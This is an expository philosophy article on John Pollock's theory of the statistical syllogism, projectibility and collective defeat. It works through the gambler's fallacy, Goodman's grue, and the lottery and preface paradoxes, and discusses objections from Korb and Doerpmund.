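The condition on the defeater changed more. In 1986 and in the 1990 book, F must be projectible with respect to H. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock instead requires H to be projectible with respect to G. The 1991 paper has no projectibility condition on the rule or the defeater, but Pollock says there that he is stating the rule only roughly and refers readers to the book.

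Some condition on H is necessary, because otherwise the reader could use the property of being either this theorem or a false one. Her theorem has this property, and nearly all the theorems that have it are false, so it would defeat her inference however reliable the book was.

The 1986 wording has an advantage for the weaker inference. Pollock holds that if F is projectible with respect to G and with respect to H, then it is projectible with respect to the combination of G and H. So whenever the defeater applies, one can reason from the narrower property instead, as long as the rate there is above one half. The wording in *Probable Probabilities* does not guarantee this, because it places no condition on how F is related to H.

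All these versions require the narrower rate to be lower. In direct inference, any different rate is a defeater, because the conclusion is a number, and a probability of 0.98 is wrong if the right figure is 0.99. The statistical syllogism concludes only that the theorem is true, and a higher rate supports that conclusion better. If "different" replaced "lower" here, a reader who learned that thousands of students had checked the theorem would have to drop her first inference and make a stronger one. The 1986 wording would always allow the stronger inference. The later wording might not, and she would then lose her reason to believe the theorem because of evidence in its favor.

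### The gambler's fallacy

A gambler watches a fair coin land heads five times in a row and concludes that the sixth toss will be tails. Pollock reconstructs this reasoning as a misuse of the statistical syllogism. He defines a fair coin as one with a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on each toss, whatever happens on the other tosses.

Six tosses have 64 equally likely results, and only one is six heads. The probability that six tosses are not all heads is therefore 63/64, or about 98 percent. The gambler applies the statistical syllogism to these six tosses and concludes that they are not all heads. He knows that the first five were heads, so he infers that the sixth is not.

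One objection is that the rule does not cover the property the gambler uses. "Not all heads" amounts to "the first is not heads, or the second is not heads", and so on, and properties built with "or" are not generally projectible. Pollock accepts this objection but prefers to rely on the usual one, that the tosses are independent. Given that the first five tosses were heads, the probability that the sixth is heads is still 1/2. All six are then heads exactly when the sixth is, so the probability that they are not all heads is also 1/2. That is lower than 63/64, and the gambler knows that the first five were heads, so he has a subproperty defeater for his inference.

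Of the 63 results that include tails, 62 have tails somewhere in the first five tosses, and the gambler has ruled these out by seeing five heads. Two results remain, one with heads on the last toss and one with tails. The probability of tails is now exactly 1/2, so the later version of the rule doesn't allow a weaker inference either.

### The fallacy restated for a coin

Pollock then gives a version that is harder to refute. Someone tosses a fair coin exactly six times and melts it down. For fair coins tossed exactly six times, the probability that at least one toss did not land heads is 63/64. The statistical syllogism now applies to the coin instead of the tosses, and supports the conclusion that at least one of its tosses did not land heads. The first five landed heads, so the sixth must be the one that did not.

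The phrase "there is a toss" is an existential quantifier. Pollock thought it unclear how such quantifiers affect projectibility, so he did not want to rely on the projectibility condition. He wanted the independence of the tosses to defeat this version too, and for that he needed a property of the coin. He chose having been tossed exactly six times, with at least five of the tosses landing heads.

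Independence gives a probability for a coin taken together with a list of its six tosses. If the first five tosses on the list landed heads, the probability that the coin had a toss that did not land heads is 1/2. Pollock needed the probability for the coin alone, given only that some list of its six tosses begins with five heads, and independence does not directly give that.

He uses the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3) to show that these two kinds of probability can differ. The number 2 begins two of the three pairs, so the probability that a pair begins with an even number is 2/3. But only two numbers, 1 and 2, begin a pair, so the probability that such a number is even is 1/2.

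Pollock's extra theorem sets out when the difference disappears. Let R be a relation, and suppose that, as a matter of necessity, every x that has R to anything has it to the same number of things. Then

prob(x is A / x has R to y) = prob(x is A / there is something to which x has R).

He extends the theorem to lists of several different things, applies it to the coin, and concludes that the probability for the coin alone is also 1/2.

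But the theorem does not apply to the property he chose, because different coins have different numbers of suitable lists. If all six tosses were heads, all 720 orderings of them begin with five heads. If one toss was tails, only the 120 orderings that put it last begin that way. Of the 64 possible results, 7 have at least five heads, and 6 of those 7 include a tails. The correct probability that some toss did not land heads, given that at least five did, is therefore 6/7.

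Since 6/7 is lower than 63/64, Pollock still has a defeater for the original inference. But a probability of 6/7, or about 86 percent, is still a fairly strong reason to believe that some toss was tails, and the gambler can again conclude that it was the sixth.

We can repair the argument by using the order of the tosses. The gambler knows that the *first* five tosses landed heads, not just that some five did. A coin has only one chronological list of its tosses, so the theorem does apply to this property, and the probability falls to 1/2. The same issue arises for Pollock's solution to the preface paradox, which uses the same theorem.

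### From "not F" to "not G"

The 1990 book bases the theory on a slightly different rule, whose conclusion is a conditional. If F is projectible with respect to G and r is above 0.5, then "prob(F/G) is at least r" is a defeasible reason for "if c is G, then c is F". The defeater is again that c is also H, F is projectible with respect to H, and prob(F/G and H) is lower than prob(F/G). If we know that c is G, we can infer from the conditional that c is F, as with the statistical syllogism. If we know instead that c is not F, we can infer that c is not G.

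Suppose a post office delivers 98 percent of first-class letters the next day. A letter takes three days, so we infer that the sender did not pay for first class. The statistical syllogism alone would not support this inference, because it would require a high proportion of late letters not to be first class, which is a different statistic. It would also require "not first class" to be projectible with respect to "late". Pollock proved in an early paper, *The Logic of Projectibility*, that projectibility does not always carry over when we reverse a conditional and negate both parts, as we do here.

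Inferences from "not F" to "not G" have a weakness familiar from statistical tests. Suppose that 9,900 of every 10,000 letters go first class, and that 2 percent of these, or 198, arrive late. The other 100 letters all arrive late, so about two thirds of all late letters are first class. If our letter is late, the inference still gives us a reason to believe that it was not first class, based on the 98 percent of first-class letters that arrive on time. The statistical syllogism, applied to late letters, gives us a reason based on only 66 percent to believe that it was first class. Pollock holds that a significantly stronger reason defeats a weaker one, so we would believe the less likely conclusion.

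Subproperty defeat does not easily solve the problem. If we count lateness as a further property of the letter, the probability that it arrived on time, given that it was first class and late, is 0. That would defeat the inference, but also every other inference from "not F" to "not G". The 1990 wording plausibly avoids this result because it requires F to be projectible with respect to H, and no sample of late letters could consist of letters that arrived on time. Under the wording in *Probable Probabilities* the problem could return, because "late" may well be projectible with respect to first-class letters. So the rule depends on the 1990 wording, and it needs a further restriction to deal with cases like the letters.

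### Deriving induction

The generic probabilities that these rules need come from statistical induction. In 1974 Pollock regarded induction as a basic principle that nothing deeper could justify. By 1990 he had rejected this view and derived induction from the acceptance rules, the calculus of nomic probabilities and his theory of direct inference. The derivation would have been circular if he had assumed any probabilities already known from experience.

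To see in simplified form how these parts can work together, take again the person who sees 503 heads in a thousand flips, and suppose the probability of heads were 0.6. By the calculus, about 99.9 percent of runs of a thousand flips would then have between 550 and 650 heads. Direct inference lets us treat this run as an ordinary one unless we know something special about it. Since 503 is outside the range, we can reason from "not F" to "not G" and conclude that the probability of heads is not 0.6. The same reasoning excludes every other value more than about 0.05 away from 0.503. The probability must then be near 0.5, which is our estimate from the sample.

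The result depends on which properties we may use. Even if the probability of heads were exactly 0.503, the chance of getting a number of heads other than 503 would be about 97 percent. If we could use the property "a number other than 503", we could exclude 0.503 too and, by similar reasoning, every other value. Either the projectibility condition or collective defeat among the conclusions has to prevent this.

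Pollock also wanted to derive enumerative induction, in which we observe that every G in a sample is F and conclude that any G would be F. This conclusion is stronger than a probability of 1, which allows exceptions. In 1983 he mentioned having used related acceptance rules to reach it. In *The theory of nomic probability* (1992), he presented the whole theory again more briefly, with induction as a kind of defeasible reasoning from probabilities.

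Under the derivation, any restriction on the acceptance rules also becomes a restriction on induction. Philosophers already accepted that induction works only for projectible properties. Pollock had added the same condition to his acceptance rules because it seemed to give the right answers, and was surprised to find that the restriction on induction followed from it. He took this as strong confirmation that he had chosen the right condition.

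## Projectibility: which properties the inference may use

Pollock took the word "projectible", and the problem behind it, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman.

### Grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. These emeralds therefore seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue as strongly as the claim that all emeralds are green. But an emerald first examined tomorrow is grue only if it is blue. The problem doesn't require any stone to change color, and any color other than green would do in place of blue.

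Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition does so depends on which words we start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t".

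Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the two conflict we should project "green". This is an appeal to habit, but Goodman did not think that a justification of induction could offer much more. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) explains that Goodman thought Hume's demand for a justification of induction had no answer and needed none. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the general rules of deduction. Goodman wanted to justify inductions in the same way, so he needed rules that fit the inductions we accept. Entrenchment fits them fairly well, but it does not explain why the words we have used in the past should be a guide to emeralds we have not examined.

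### A recipe for defeating any inference

Pollock's less familiar claim is that the statistical syllogism has the same weakness. To see why, suppose a factory has made 100,000 light bulbs, and 95 percent of them work. One in every thousand has a serial number ending in 417, which has nothing to do with whether the bulb works. We have a bulb from this factory whose number ends in 417, and we infer by the statistical syllogism that it works.

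Let G be the property of being a bulb from the factory, F the property of working, and K the property of having a number that ends in 417. We now define H as "does not work, or has a number ending in 417". Our bulb is H because of its number. So are the 5,000 bulbs that do not work and 94 other working bulbs whose numbers end in 417. Of these 5,095 bulbs, only 95 work:

prob(F/G and H) = 0.00095 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.019.

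Since this is far below 0.95, H would defeat our inference if subproperty defeat could use it. Three irrelevant digits would then require us to stop believing that the bulb works. Every bulb has some last three digits, so the recipe would defeat the same inference for every bulb the factory has made. The recipe requires only a rare property of the case that is independent of F, and every case has many. The property of being either this theorem or a false one, which threatened the inference of the topology textbook's reader, comes from the same recipe.

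Starting from a narrower description avoids the problem for this H, but not for others. Of the 100 bulbs whose numbers end in 417, 95 work, and since all 100 are H, adding H to the description cannot lower the rate. But our bulb also came off the line at a particular minute and went into a particular box, and we can construct a new H from each of these facts. To avoid the problem for every such H, we would need to know the rate for a description that included all these facts and any others like them.

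Pollock instead restricts the properties that may act as defeaters, and both of his wordings exclude H. His 1990 version requires "works" to be projectible with respect to H. The only H bulbs that work are those with numbers ending in 417, and however many of them we tested, we would have no reason to think that the other H bulbs work, since those are H precisely because they don't work. The version in *Probable Probabilities* requires H to be projectible with respect to bulbs from the factory. If we collected bulbs with numbers ending in 417, we would know without testing them that they were all H. If this supported the claim that all the factory's bulbs are H, we could conclude that every bulb with a different number is broken.

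### Gerrymandered conclusions

A similar trick works on the conclusion of the syllogism. Consider the property "does not work, or has a number that does not end in 417". Only the 95 working bulbs with that ending lack it, so 99.9 percent of the bulbs have it. The syllogism would then support the conclusion that our bulb has it too. Since our bulb's number ends in 417, it would follow that the bulb does not work. This argument rests on a higher probability than the 95 percent we began with.

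Subproperty defeat can block this argument. We know that our bulb's number ends in 417, and only 5 percent of the bulbs with such numbers have the property in question. The gambler waiting for tails made the same mistake.

In *Epistemology and Probability*, Pollock constructed a version that subproperty defeat can't block. Applied to the bulb, it needs a fair coin that someone has tossed five times out of our sight. The tosses have 32 possible sequences, and for each one we form the claim that either the bulb does not work or the tosses did not come out in that sequence. The claim is false only if the bulb works and that sequence came up, which has a probability of 0.95/32, or about 3 percent, so each of the 32 claims is about 97 percent probable. But one of the sequences did come up, so if all 32 claims are true, the bulb does not work.

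Nothing we know about the tosses would lower the probability of any one claim. A more reliable bulb would not help, because a few more tosses would make each claim more probable than the bulb's working. Pollock concluded that if high probability were always a defeasible reason for belief, a probability below 1 could never warrant believing anything. He blocked the argument by requiring conclusions to be projectible, which these claims are not, because they use "or" to join unrelated things.

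### Induction inherits the restriction

Since Pollock derives induction from the statistical syllogism, he can say that "grue" is unfit for induction because it is unfit for the syllogism. He still had to show that the restriction he derived was the one Goodman's puzzle requires. In *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction*, Pollock calls B inductively projectible with respect to A if finding a set of As that are all B is a defeasible reason to believe that any A would be B, and learning that some things are not B would not defeat this reason.

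The condition about things that are not B matters in a well-known puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so it seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Seeing many shoes and no ravens might support the claim that there are no ravens, which implies that all non-black things are non-ravens. But this support disappears once we learn that there are ravens, so it does not make "non-raven" inductively projectible. In *The Logic of Projectibility*, Pollock had already offered his result about reversed and negated conditionals as a solution to this puzzle.

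Pollock argued that inductive projectibility is the same as the projectibility his statistical syllogism requires, because both obey the same rules for "and", "or" and "not". The shared rules make his claim plausible but don't prove it, since two different sets of properties could obey the same rules.

### And, or, not

Pollock holds that if A and B are both projectible with respect to C, then so is "A and B". Properties built with "or" or "not" from projectible properties need not be projectible. He therefore thinks that most properties are unprojectible and that "grue" is not unusual.

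An urn example from Freitag's *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox* shows why properties containing "or" cause trouble. We have drawn 99 of the urn's 100 balls and found them all to be plastic, but nobody has noted their colors. We also know that the urn held one wooden ball, so the last ball must be wooden. Since all 99 drawn balls are plastic, they are all "plastic or blue". If we could project this property, the last ball would also be plastic or blue, and since it is wooden, it would be blue. The same reasoning would let us predict that it is radioactive, or that the Queen will kiss it.

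"Plastic" and "blue" are both projectible properties of balls, but "plastic or blue" is not projectible here. This means that the negation of a projectible property is not always projectible. "Plastic or blue" means the same as "not (not plastic and not blue)". Since joining projectible properties with "and" gives another projectible property, "plastic or blue" would be projectible if negation always preserved projectibility.

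Some properties built with "or" look harmless, though. Suppose a gardener has grown 1,000 tulips from a supplier's mixed bulbs, and 500 came up red and 500 yellow. She surely has good reason to think that the next one will be red or yellow. The syllogism gives her no reason to expect either color on its own, since neither rate is above one half. She can infer by statistical induction that the probability of each color is about 0.5, and then by the probability calculus that the probability of "red or yellow" is about 1. But if "red or yellow" is not projectible, she cannot use the syllogism to conclude that the next tulip will be one or the other.

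Pollock can treat this as an exception, because he holds only that such properties are not automatically projectible. But his rules give no way to recognize the exceptions, and looking for the word "or" doesn't help. "Works" is equivalent to "works and has a number ending in 417, or works and has some other number", but that does not make it suspect. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock also counts properties as identical if the laws of nature guarantee that they apply to the same things, so rewording cannot make a projectible property unprojectible. If the wording does matter, projectibility has to belong to concepts rather than properties, and we would need an account of when a concept really is a disjunction.

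The gardener has seen both red and yellow tulips, so if she learns that the next one is not red, she should expect it to be yellow. But we know that the 99 balls are "plastic or blue" only because they are plastic, so learning that the last ball is wooden gives us no evidence about its color. Whether we can project a property may therefore depend on how we know that the sample has it.

### Which accounts exclude H?

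Pollock admitted in *Probable Probabilities* that "no one has a good analysis of projectibility". We can compare the existing proposals by applying them to H, the property of either not working or having a number that ends in 417.

H can sometimes be a good defeater, however. Suppose we haven't seen our bulb's number, but a colleague has read it and tested the bulb. We ask her whether the bulb either does not work or has a number ending in 417, and she truthfully answers yes. She would give this answer for 5,095 of the 100,000 bulbs, and only 95 of those work, so we should now believe that ours is broken. Pollock's restriction prevents H from acting as a subproperty defeater even here. His theory can still reach the right answer in another way, provided that "does not end in 417" is projectible. Since 99.9 percent of the numbers end differently, we infer that ours does too, and it follows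 from our colleague's answer that the bulb does not work. This is a rebutting defeater, based on a higher probability than the 95 percent that supported the inference that the bulb works.

One early idea was to exclude properties that refer to a particular time or place. It fails on H, which refers to neither.

Entrenchment easily excludes H, since nobody makes predictions with it. It is less convincing for defeaters that are genuine but new. If a hospital discovers a gene variant that halves the success rate of a drug, its doctors should stop expecting carriers to recover, even though nobody has made a prediction about that variant before. Goodman let new terms inherit some entrenchment from related older ones, which may be enough for the gene variant. But on his account H is unfit for the inference only because we have not used it to make predictions. If the factory's inspectors began sorting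 bulbs by H, it would slowly become entrenched, but the last three digits of our bulb's number would still be no reason to think the bulb broken.

W. V. Quine and David Lewis appealed to natural properties, which are properties whose instances really resemble one another. Broken bulbs and working bulbs numbered 417 have no special resemblance, so H seems to fail this test. But theorems that come after an error in their chapter don't resemble one another much either, and Pollock needs the property of being such a theorem as a defeater. Lewis allowed for degrees of naturalness, with a property being less natural the more complicated its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Degrees of naturalness don't separate the two cases, because H is hardly more complicated than "does not work", while a definition of "theorem" in basic physical terms would be enormous. Freitag adds that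 such accounts have to explain both what the favored feature is and why it should matter to induction, and he thinks none has done so satisfactorily.

Another group of accounts, which Frank Jackson began in 1975, is based on what would have happened if nobody had examined the emeralds. They would still have been green, but they would not have been grue. A speaker of the "grue" language could insist that unexamined emeralds would still have been grue and therefore blue. Jared Warren, writing in dialectica (2021), replies that she may believe that examining a stone affects its color, in which case our general scientific knowledge counts against her. Or she may agree with us about the physical facts but use "similar" and "would have" so differently that she no longer disagrees with us about anything. In that case her reasoning still fails, because after time t she will deduce that a newly found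 emerald is blue and then see that it is green.

Even if Warren is right about grue, this approach does not help with H. If our bulb works, it would not have been H with a different number, but if it is broken, it would still have been H. We could therefore use this test to exclude H only if we already knew whether the bulb works, which is what we are trying to find out. Freitag raises a similar objection to Jackson about balls whose colors nobody has checked. According to Warren's dialectica article, some later versions require only that the claim about what would have happened be true, not that anyone know it. On such a version, H would be unfit if the bulb works and might be fit if it is broken, but we could not tell which case applies.

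On Freitag's own account, no property is projectible or unprojectible in itself, because projectibility depends on which of our beliefs rest on others. His example is a man who believes that Kurt Gödel was a great logician or a great lover, but only because he believes that Gödel was a great logician. If he found out that someone else had proved Gödel's theorem, he should give up the whole belief. A woman who held the same belief only because she knew Gödel as a lover could keep it. Similarly, we know that the emeralds are grue only because we know that they are green and that we have examined them. We cannot project "examined" to emeralds that we know to be unexamined, and Freitag holds that we therefore cannot project evidence that depends on "examined" either. Our knowledge that the emeralds are green comes from looking at them and does not depend on any belief about which stones belong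 to our sample.

Freitag's rule covers inductions, but we can adapt it to defeaters. On the adapted rule, H is not a defeater if we know that the case is H only because we know that it is K, and we also know that the rate of F is no lower among Gs that are K. This excludes H when we have read the bulb's number, and it also excludes the versions based on the bulb's box or minute of manufacture. H can still be a defeater after our colleague's answer, because we then know that the bulb is H without relying on its number. None of the other accounts distinguishes these two situations so directly.

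The adapted rule still doesn't cover every case. The reader of the topology textbook knows that her theorem is "this theorem or a false one" only because it is this theorem, and she doesn't know the rate of truth for the property of being this theorem. The rule therefore doesn't exclude that defeater. If we dropped the requirement that she know the rate, the rule would also exclude good defeaters. For example, she knows her theorem follows an error only because she knows it follows a particular error in chapter 5, and she has no separate rate for theorems that follow that particular error. Freitag also leaves dependence between beliefs undefined and suggests that it may not be definable in simpler terms.

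The unsolved case matters most for Pollock's last papers, where he argues that certain inferences about unknown probabilities give the right answer in almost all cases. He then uses the statistical syllogism to conclude that they do in the case at hand. Someone could object that the case at hand also has the property of "being this very case or one where the inference goes wrong", and that the inference goes wrong in nearly all cases with that property. Pollock needs a restriction that excludes such properties but allows his own, which are also complicated. In *Probable Probabilities* he assumes "without argument" that his own properties qualify.

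## The lottery paradox and collective defeat

In Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961), a lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 has a 999,999 in a million chance of losing, which seems high enough for us to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. But if we combine these beliefs, we conclude that no ticket will win, even though we know that one will.

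Three plausible principles lead to this contradiction:

- We may believe anything that is probable enough.
- If we may believe each of several things, we may believe all of them together.
- We may not believe a contradiction.

Raising the standard for "probable enough" doesn't help, because a bigger lottery will meet any standard short of certainty. Kyburg gave up the principle about combining beliefs. He was willing to believe of each ticket that it would lose, without combining these beliefs into one. Pollock objected that this leaves deduction with no significant role in forming beliefs, since most deductions combine several premises. He instead restricted the principle about high probability, so that we are not permitted to believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

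### How the tickets defeat one another

Pollock did not simply declare lotteries an exception. He derived his answer from the way defeasible arguments interact:

1. The statistical syllogism gives us a reason of strength 0.999999 to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
2. It gives us equally strong reasons to believe that ticket 2 will lose, that ticket 3 will lose, and so on up to the last ticket.
3. We know that one ticket will win. If all the others lose, the winner must be ticket 1.
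4. We therefore have an argument that ticket 1 will win.
5. An argument is as strong as its weakest link. No link in this argument is weaker than 0.999999, so it is as strong as the argument that ticket 1 will lose.

The two arguments defeat each other, so we are not justified in believing either that ticket 1 will lose or that it will win. Since we can repeat the reasoning for any ticket, we have to withhold belief about all of them.

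Pollock calls this collective defeat, and he states it as a general principle. Suppose we are warranted in believing R, and we have equally good defeasible reasons for each of a set of conclusions that together contradict R. Suppose also that the set is minimal, so the contradiction disappears if we drop any one conclusion, and that nothing else defeats our reasons. Then those reasons do not warrant any of the conclusions. Without minimality, we could add "the President is visiting Guatemala" to the beliefs about the tickets, and the principle would count that belief as defeated too.

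The simplest case of collective defeat has only two conclusions. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), Pollock described one friend saying that it is raining and another, equally reliable, saying that it is sunny. Someone with no other evidence should believe neither. Pollock thought it irrational to choose at random which to believe, though he allowed that it can be sensible to act on a random choice, for example between two equally good picnic sites.

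The weakest-link principle is the step in the derivation most open to dispute. The probability that all the tickets other than ticket 1 will lose is one in a million. If we measured the strength of an argument by the probability that all its premises are true, the argument that ticket 1 will win would be too weak to defeat anything. Pollock reaffirmed the principle in 2002. It fits his defense of deduction, because if arguments grew weaker with every uncertain premise, a long deduction from well-supported beliefs might not support its conclusion.

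Pollock also argued more directly against believing that a ticket will lose. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar and has one chance in a million of winning a billion dollars. On average it is worth a thousand dollars, so we should buy it. But Pollock argues that if we were justified in believing that it would lose, and not just that it would probably lose, buying it would be irrational however large the prize. This argument seems to rule out beliefs that he accepts. Pollock thinks we are justified in believing the newspaper's report that the President is in Guatemala. Yet if someone offered us, for one dollar, a bet that pays a billion dollars if the President is not there, we should take that bet as well.

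Another problem arises if we learned about the lottery from a newspaper, because our belief that a ticket will win is then defeasible. If we conclude of each of the million tickets that it will lose, it follows that no ticket will win, which seems to give us an argument against the newspaper's report. Every report of a fair lottery would then give us reason to reject it. Pollock replies that this argument is self-defeating, because some of its steps defeat others, and that a self-defeating argument cannot defeat anything else.

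### The preface

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in all his earlier books, so he admits in the preface that this one probably contains mistakes too. He seems reasonable, but his claims, together with the belief that at least one of them is false, form a minimal contradictory set, just as the beliefs about the tickets do. If collective defeat applied here, he could not believe any of the claims in his book.

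Pollock saw that the problem would spread well beyond authors. For example, he believed that Alaska exists, but only because he had read about it. Color vision is surely no more than 99.9 percent reliable, and at that rate the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 independent judgments of color is over 99.99 percent. Every judgment of color belongs to such a set. If the belief that the set contains a mistake could defeat the judgments in it, nobody would be justified in believing that a tomato is red.

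His solution depends on how the truth of some members of each set affects the probability of the rest. If we learn that every ticket but one has lost, the last ticket is certain to win. But if we learn that 9,999 of the color judgments are correct, the last one is still 99.9 percent likely to be correct. In a book, the truth of the other claims normally makes the remaining claim more likely or leaves its probability unchanged.

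Suppose we accept all the color judgments except one. Only that one could be mistaken, so the probability that the set contains a mistake falls from over 99.99 percent to 0.1 percent. This lower probability gives us a subproperty defeater for the belief that there is a mistake. In the lottery we have no such defeater, because we know for certain that one ticket will win.

This solution looks circular, since it uses the judgments to defeat the belief that threatens them. In 1986 Pollock answered that undercutting defeaters take precedence over rebutting ones. He imagined a room that sometimes fills with green poison gas. A warning light inside is green when the air is safe and white when there is gas, but the gas makes the white light look green through the window. The owners put a television camera right in front of the light. If the light looks green through the window and white on the screen,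 the two appearances support contradictory conclusions. But if the light is white, there is gas in the room, which explains why the light looks green through the window, so we should believe the screen.

By 1994 Pollock no longer needed a separate rule about precedence. In a book with only three claims, the argument against any one of them depends on the other two and on the belief that the book contains a mistake. If we reject just one claim, the other two still undercut the belief in a mistake, so we have no argument against the claim we rejected. If we reject two, the argument against each fails because it depends on the other as a premise. The only stable result is to accept all three claims, and the same reasoning works for a book of any length.

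Pollock's calculation needs repair because it uses the theorem he had misapplied to the melted coin. Given only that *some* 9,999 of the judgments are correct, the probability of a mistake is about 91 percent, not 0.1 percent. A single mistake could be in any of 10,000 places, so sets with one mistake are about ten times as common as sets with none. We can repair the calculation, as with the coin, by using the order of the judgments. Given that the first 9,999 are correct, the probability that the 10,000th is mistaken is 0.1 percent.

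### What the author may believe

On Pollock's solution, the author may believe all of his claims together as well as each one, and so may believe that his book contains no mistakes. Pollock accepted this surprising consequence. He suggested that it seems paradoxical only because we confuse a generic probability with a singular one. Books of this sort usually contain mistakes, but we cannot conclude by direct inference that this book probably does. Since the author is warranted in believing every claim in it, the probability that it contains a mistake is zero.

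This is hard to accept. Suppose 100,000 people each make 10,000 judgments of color. All of them may believe that they made no mistakes, but only about five will be right. If someone offered each of them a one-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if they made a mistake, they would all refuse it, and nearly all would miss a 99-dollar profit.

Keith Lehrer defended a similar attitude in 1990. He proposed that we may aim to accept every truth and reject every falsehood, and that a person with this aim can reasonably refuse to believe that some of her beliefs are false, since holding that belief would guarantee that she fails. But an author can hope to have made no mistakes without believing it, and can still print a list of corrections.

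### Can any inference become a lottery?

In *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (1992), Kevin Korb argued that Pollock's system "fails to allow for induction at all" because we can turn almost any inference into a lottery by dividing the possibilities finely enough.

A raffle with 202 tickets, 200 blue and 2 red, illustrates Korb's argument. One ticket will win. The probability that the winner is blue is about 99 percent, so the statistical syllogism gives us a good reason to believe that it is. Each ticket has about a 99.5 percent chance of losing, but by collective defeat we may not believe of any ticket, including the two red ones, that it will lose. If the winner is blue, both red tickets lose. Since we may not believe that they will lose, Korb concludes that we may not believe that the winner is blue.

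Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, first published in 1997, replied that Korb had chosen the wrong set. If we are warranted in believing that the winner is blue, the beliefs that the 200 blue tickets will lose already contradict that belief, so the set that also includes beliefs about the red tickets is not minimal. Only the beliefs about the blue tickets defeat one another, and we can infer from the color of the winner that the red tickets will lose.

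Doerpmund's reply assumes that we are warranted in believing that the winner is blue, which Korb denies. That belief is only defeasible, and it forms a minimal contradictory set with the 200 beliefs that the blue tickets will lose. Those 200 beliefs imply that the winner is red, and by the weakest-link principle the argument for red has a strength of 99.5 percent, against 99 percent for the belief that the winner is blue. The beliefs about the tickets also defeat one another, but on Pollock's account collectively defeated arguments can still defeat others, and his solution to the lottery depends on this. Pollock also can't call the argument self-defeating, as he did in the newspaper case, because our reasons for expecting each ticket to lose don't depend on the winner's being blue. So Korb seems to be right about the raffle.

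It is less clear that Korb is right about every inference, because most do not come already divided into cases the way a raffle is divided into tickets. We could divide up the possibility that the President is in Guatemala by using an unrelated lottery, so that one case is "the President is in Guatemala and ticket 1 wins", another is "the President is in Guatemala and ticket 2 wins", and so on. Denying the first case means believing that either the President is not in Guatemala or ticket 1 loses. Such beliefs are not projectible, like the claims that joined the light bulb to the coin tosses, so this version of Korb's argument fails at its first step.

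Some natural divisions do cause trouble, though. Doerpmund recounts an example that the computer scientist David Poole gave in 1991. All we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. Every kind of bird is unusual in some way, which gives us a reason to think Tweety does not belong to it. She is probably not an emu or a penguin, because birds normally fly, and probably not a hummingbird, because birds are normally bigger. If we go through all the kinds, we conclude that Tweety is no kind of bird. Poole thought this was typical of classes with exceptions, since we distinguish subclasses because they differ from the rest.

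Doerpmund thought that on Pollock's theory we would have no opinion about Tweety's kind but could still believe that she flies. Reasoning as in the raffle suggests that we could not believe even that. Suppose 98 percent of birds fly, and no single kind makes up more than 1 percent of birds. We then have a reason of at least 99 percent to believe that Tweety is not a canary, and the same holds for every other kind that flies. Together these beliefs imply that she does not fly, and each has better support than the belief that she does.

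Pollock could reply that "not a canary" is not projectible, since the negation of a projectible property need not be. But it is then hard to see why "not drawn" should be projectible for lottery tickets. If it isn't, the syllogism never supported the belief that a ticket will lose, and Pollock does not need collective defeat to solve the lottery paradox. If it is, he needs to explain why "not drawn" is projectible when "not a canary" is not. The projectibility condition protects most ordinary inferences from Korb's argument, but it protects the inference about Tweety only if Pollock changes his account of the lottery.

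### Doerpmund's proof

Doerpmund has a different objection, based on Pollock's solution to the preface paradox. He describes a lottery with a million tickets in which one draw in every hundred has no winner. We have good reason to believe that some ticket will win, since the probability is 99 percent. But suppose we accept that all the tickets except one will lose, just as Pollock accepts all the color judgments except one. The probability that some ticket will win then falls to about 1 in 10,000, because a draw with no winner is far more likely than a win for the remaining ticket. We would have to give up the belief that some ticket will win, and could go on to believe that every ticket will lose.

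Pollock would presumably reply that the tickets count against one another, unlike the claims in a book. If all the others lose, this one is slightly more likely to win. But its chance of losing only falls from 99.9999 percent to 99.99 percent. That is still a very strong reason to believe it will lose, so the reasoner can make the inference again.

Doerpmund then generalizes. Let P be any proposition with a probability below 1, and divide it into N equally likely cases. If N is large, each case is improbable, so we have a reason to believe that it is false. Suppose we accept that all the cases except one are false. P is then true only if the remaining case is true, and its probability is

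Pr(P / the other cases are false) = Pr(remaining case) / (Pr(not P) + Pr(remaining case)).

For example, let Pr(not P) = 0.01 and N = 200. Each case has a probability of 0.99/200, or 0.00495, so the result is 0.00495/0.01495, or about 0.33. Doerpmund uses 1/N for the probability of each case instead of Pr(P)/N, which barely changes the result here, since 0.005/0.015 is also about 0.33. The raffle gives nearly the same numbers. If 199 of the blue tickets lose, one blue ticket and two red ones remain, so the probability that the winner is blue is one third.

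The probability of P has fallen from 0.99 to 0.33. This defeats our reason to believe P, and since 0.33 is below one half, we cannot make a weaker inference to P either. A larger N can do the same to any proposition that is not certain. Doerpmund concludes that in Pollock's system we can never accept a proposition with a probability below 1.

The obvious reply is that we should never have accepted that the other 199 cases are all false, because the probability of that is only 1.5 percent. Doerpmund rightly says that Pollock cannot use this reply, because it would also ruin his solution to the preface paradox. There, Pollock accepts all 9,999 color judgments, although the probability that they are all correct is less than 0.005 percent.

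A better reply is that, in this example, accepting that some blue tickets will lose considerably weakens our reason to believe that the others will. When we accept that 199 blue tickets will lose, the chance that the last one will lose drops from 99.5 to 67 percent. The assumption that weakens our reason to believe P also weakens our reason to believe that this ticket will lose, which doesn't happen with the claims in a book. So Doerpmund has not shown that we should believe that all 200 blue tickets will lose. But Korb's argument still defeats the belief that the winner is blue.

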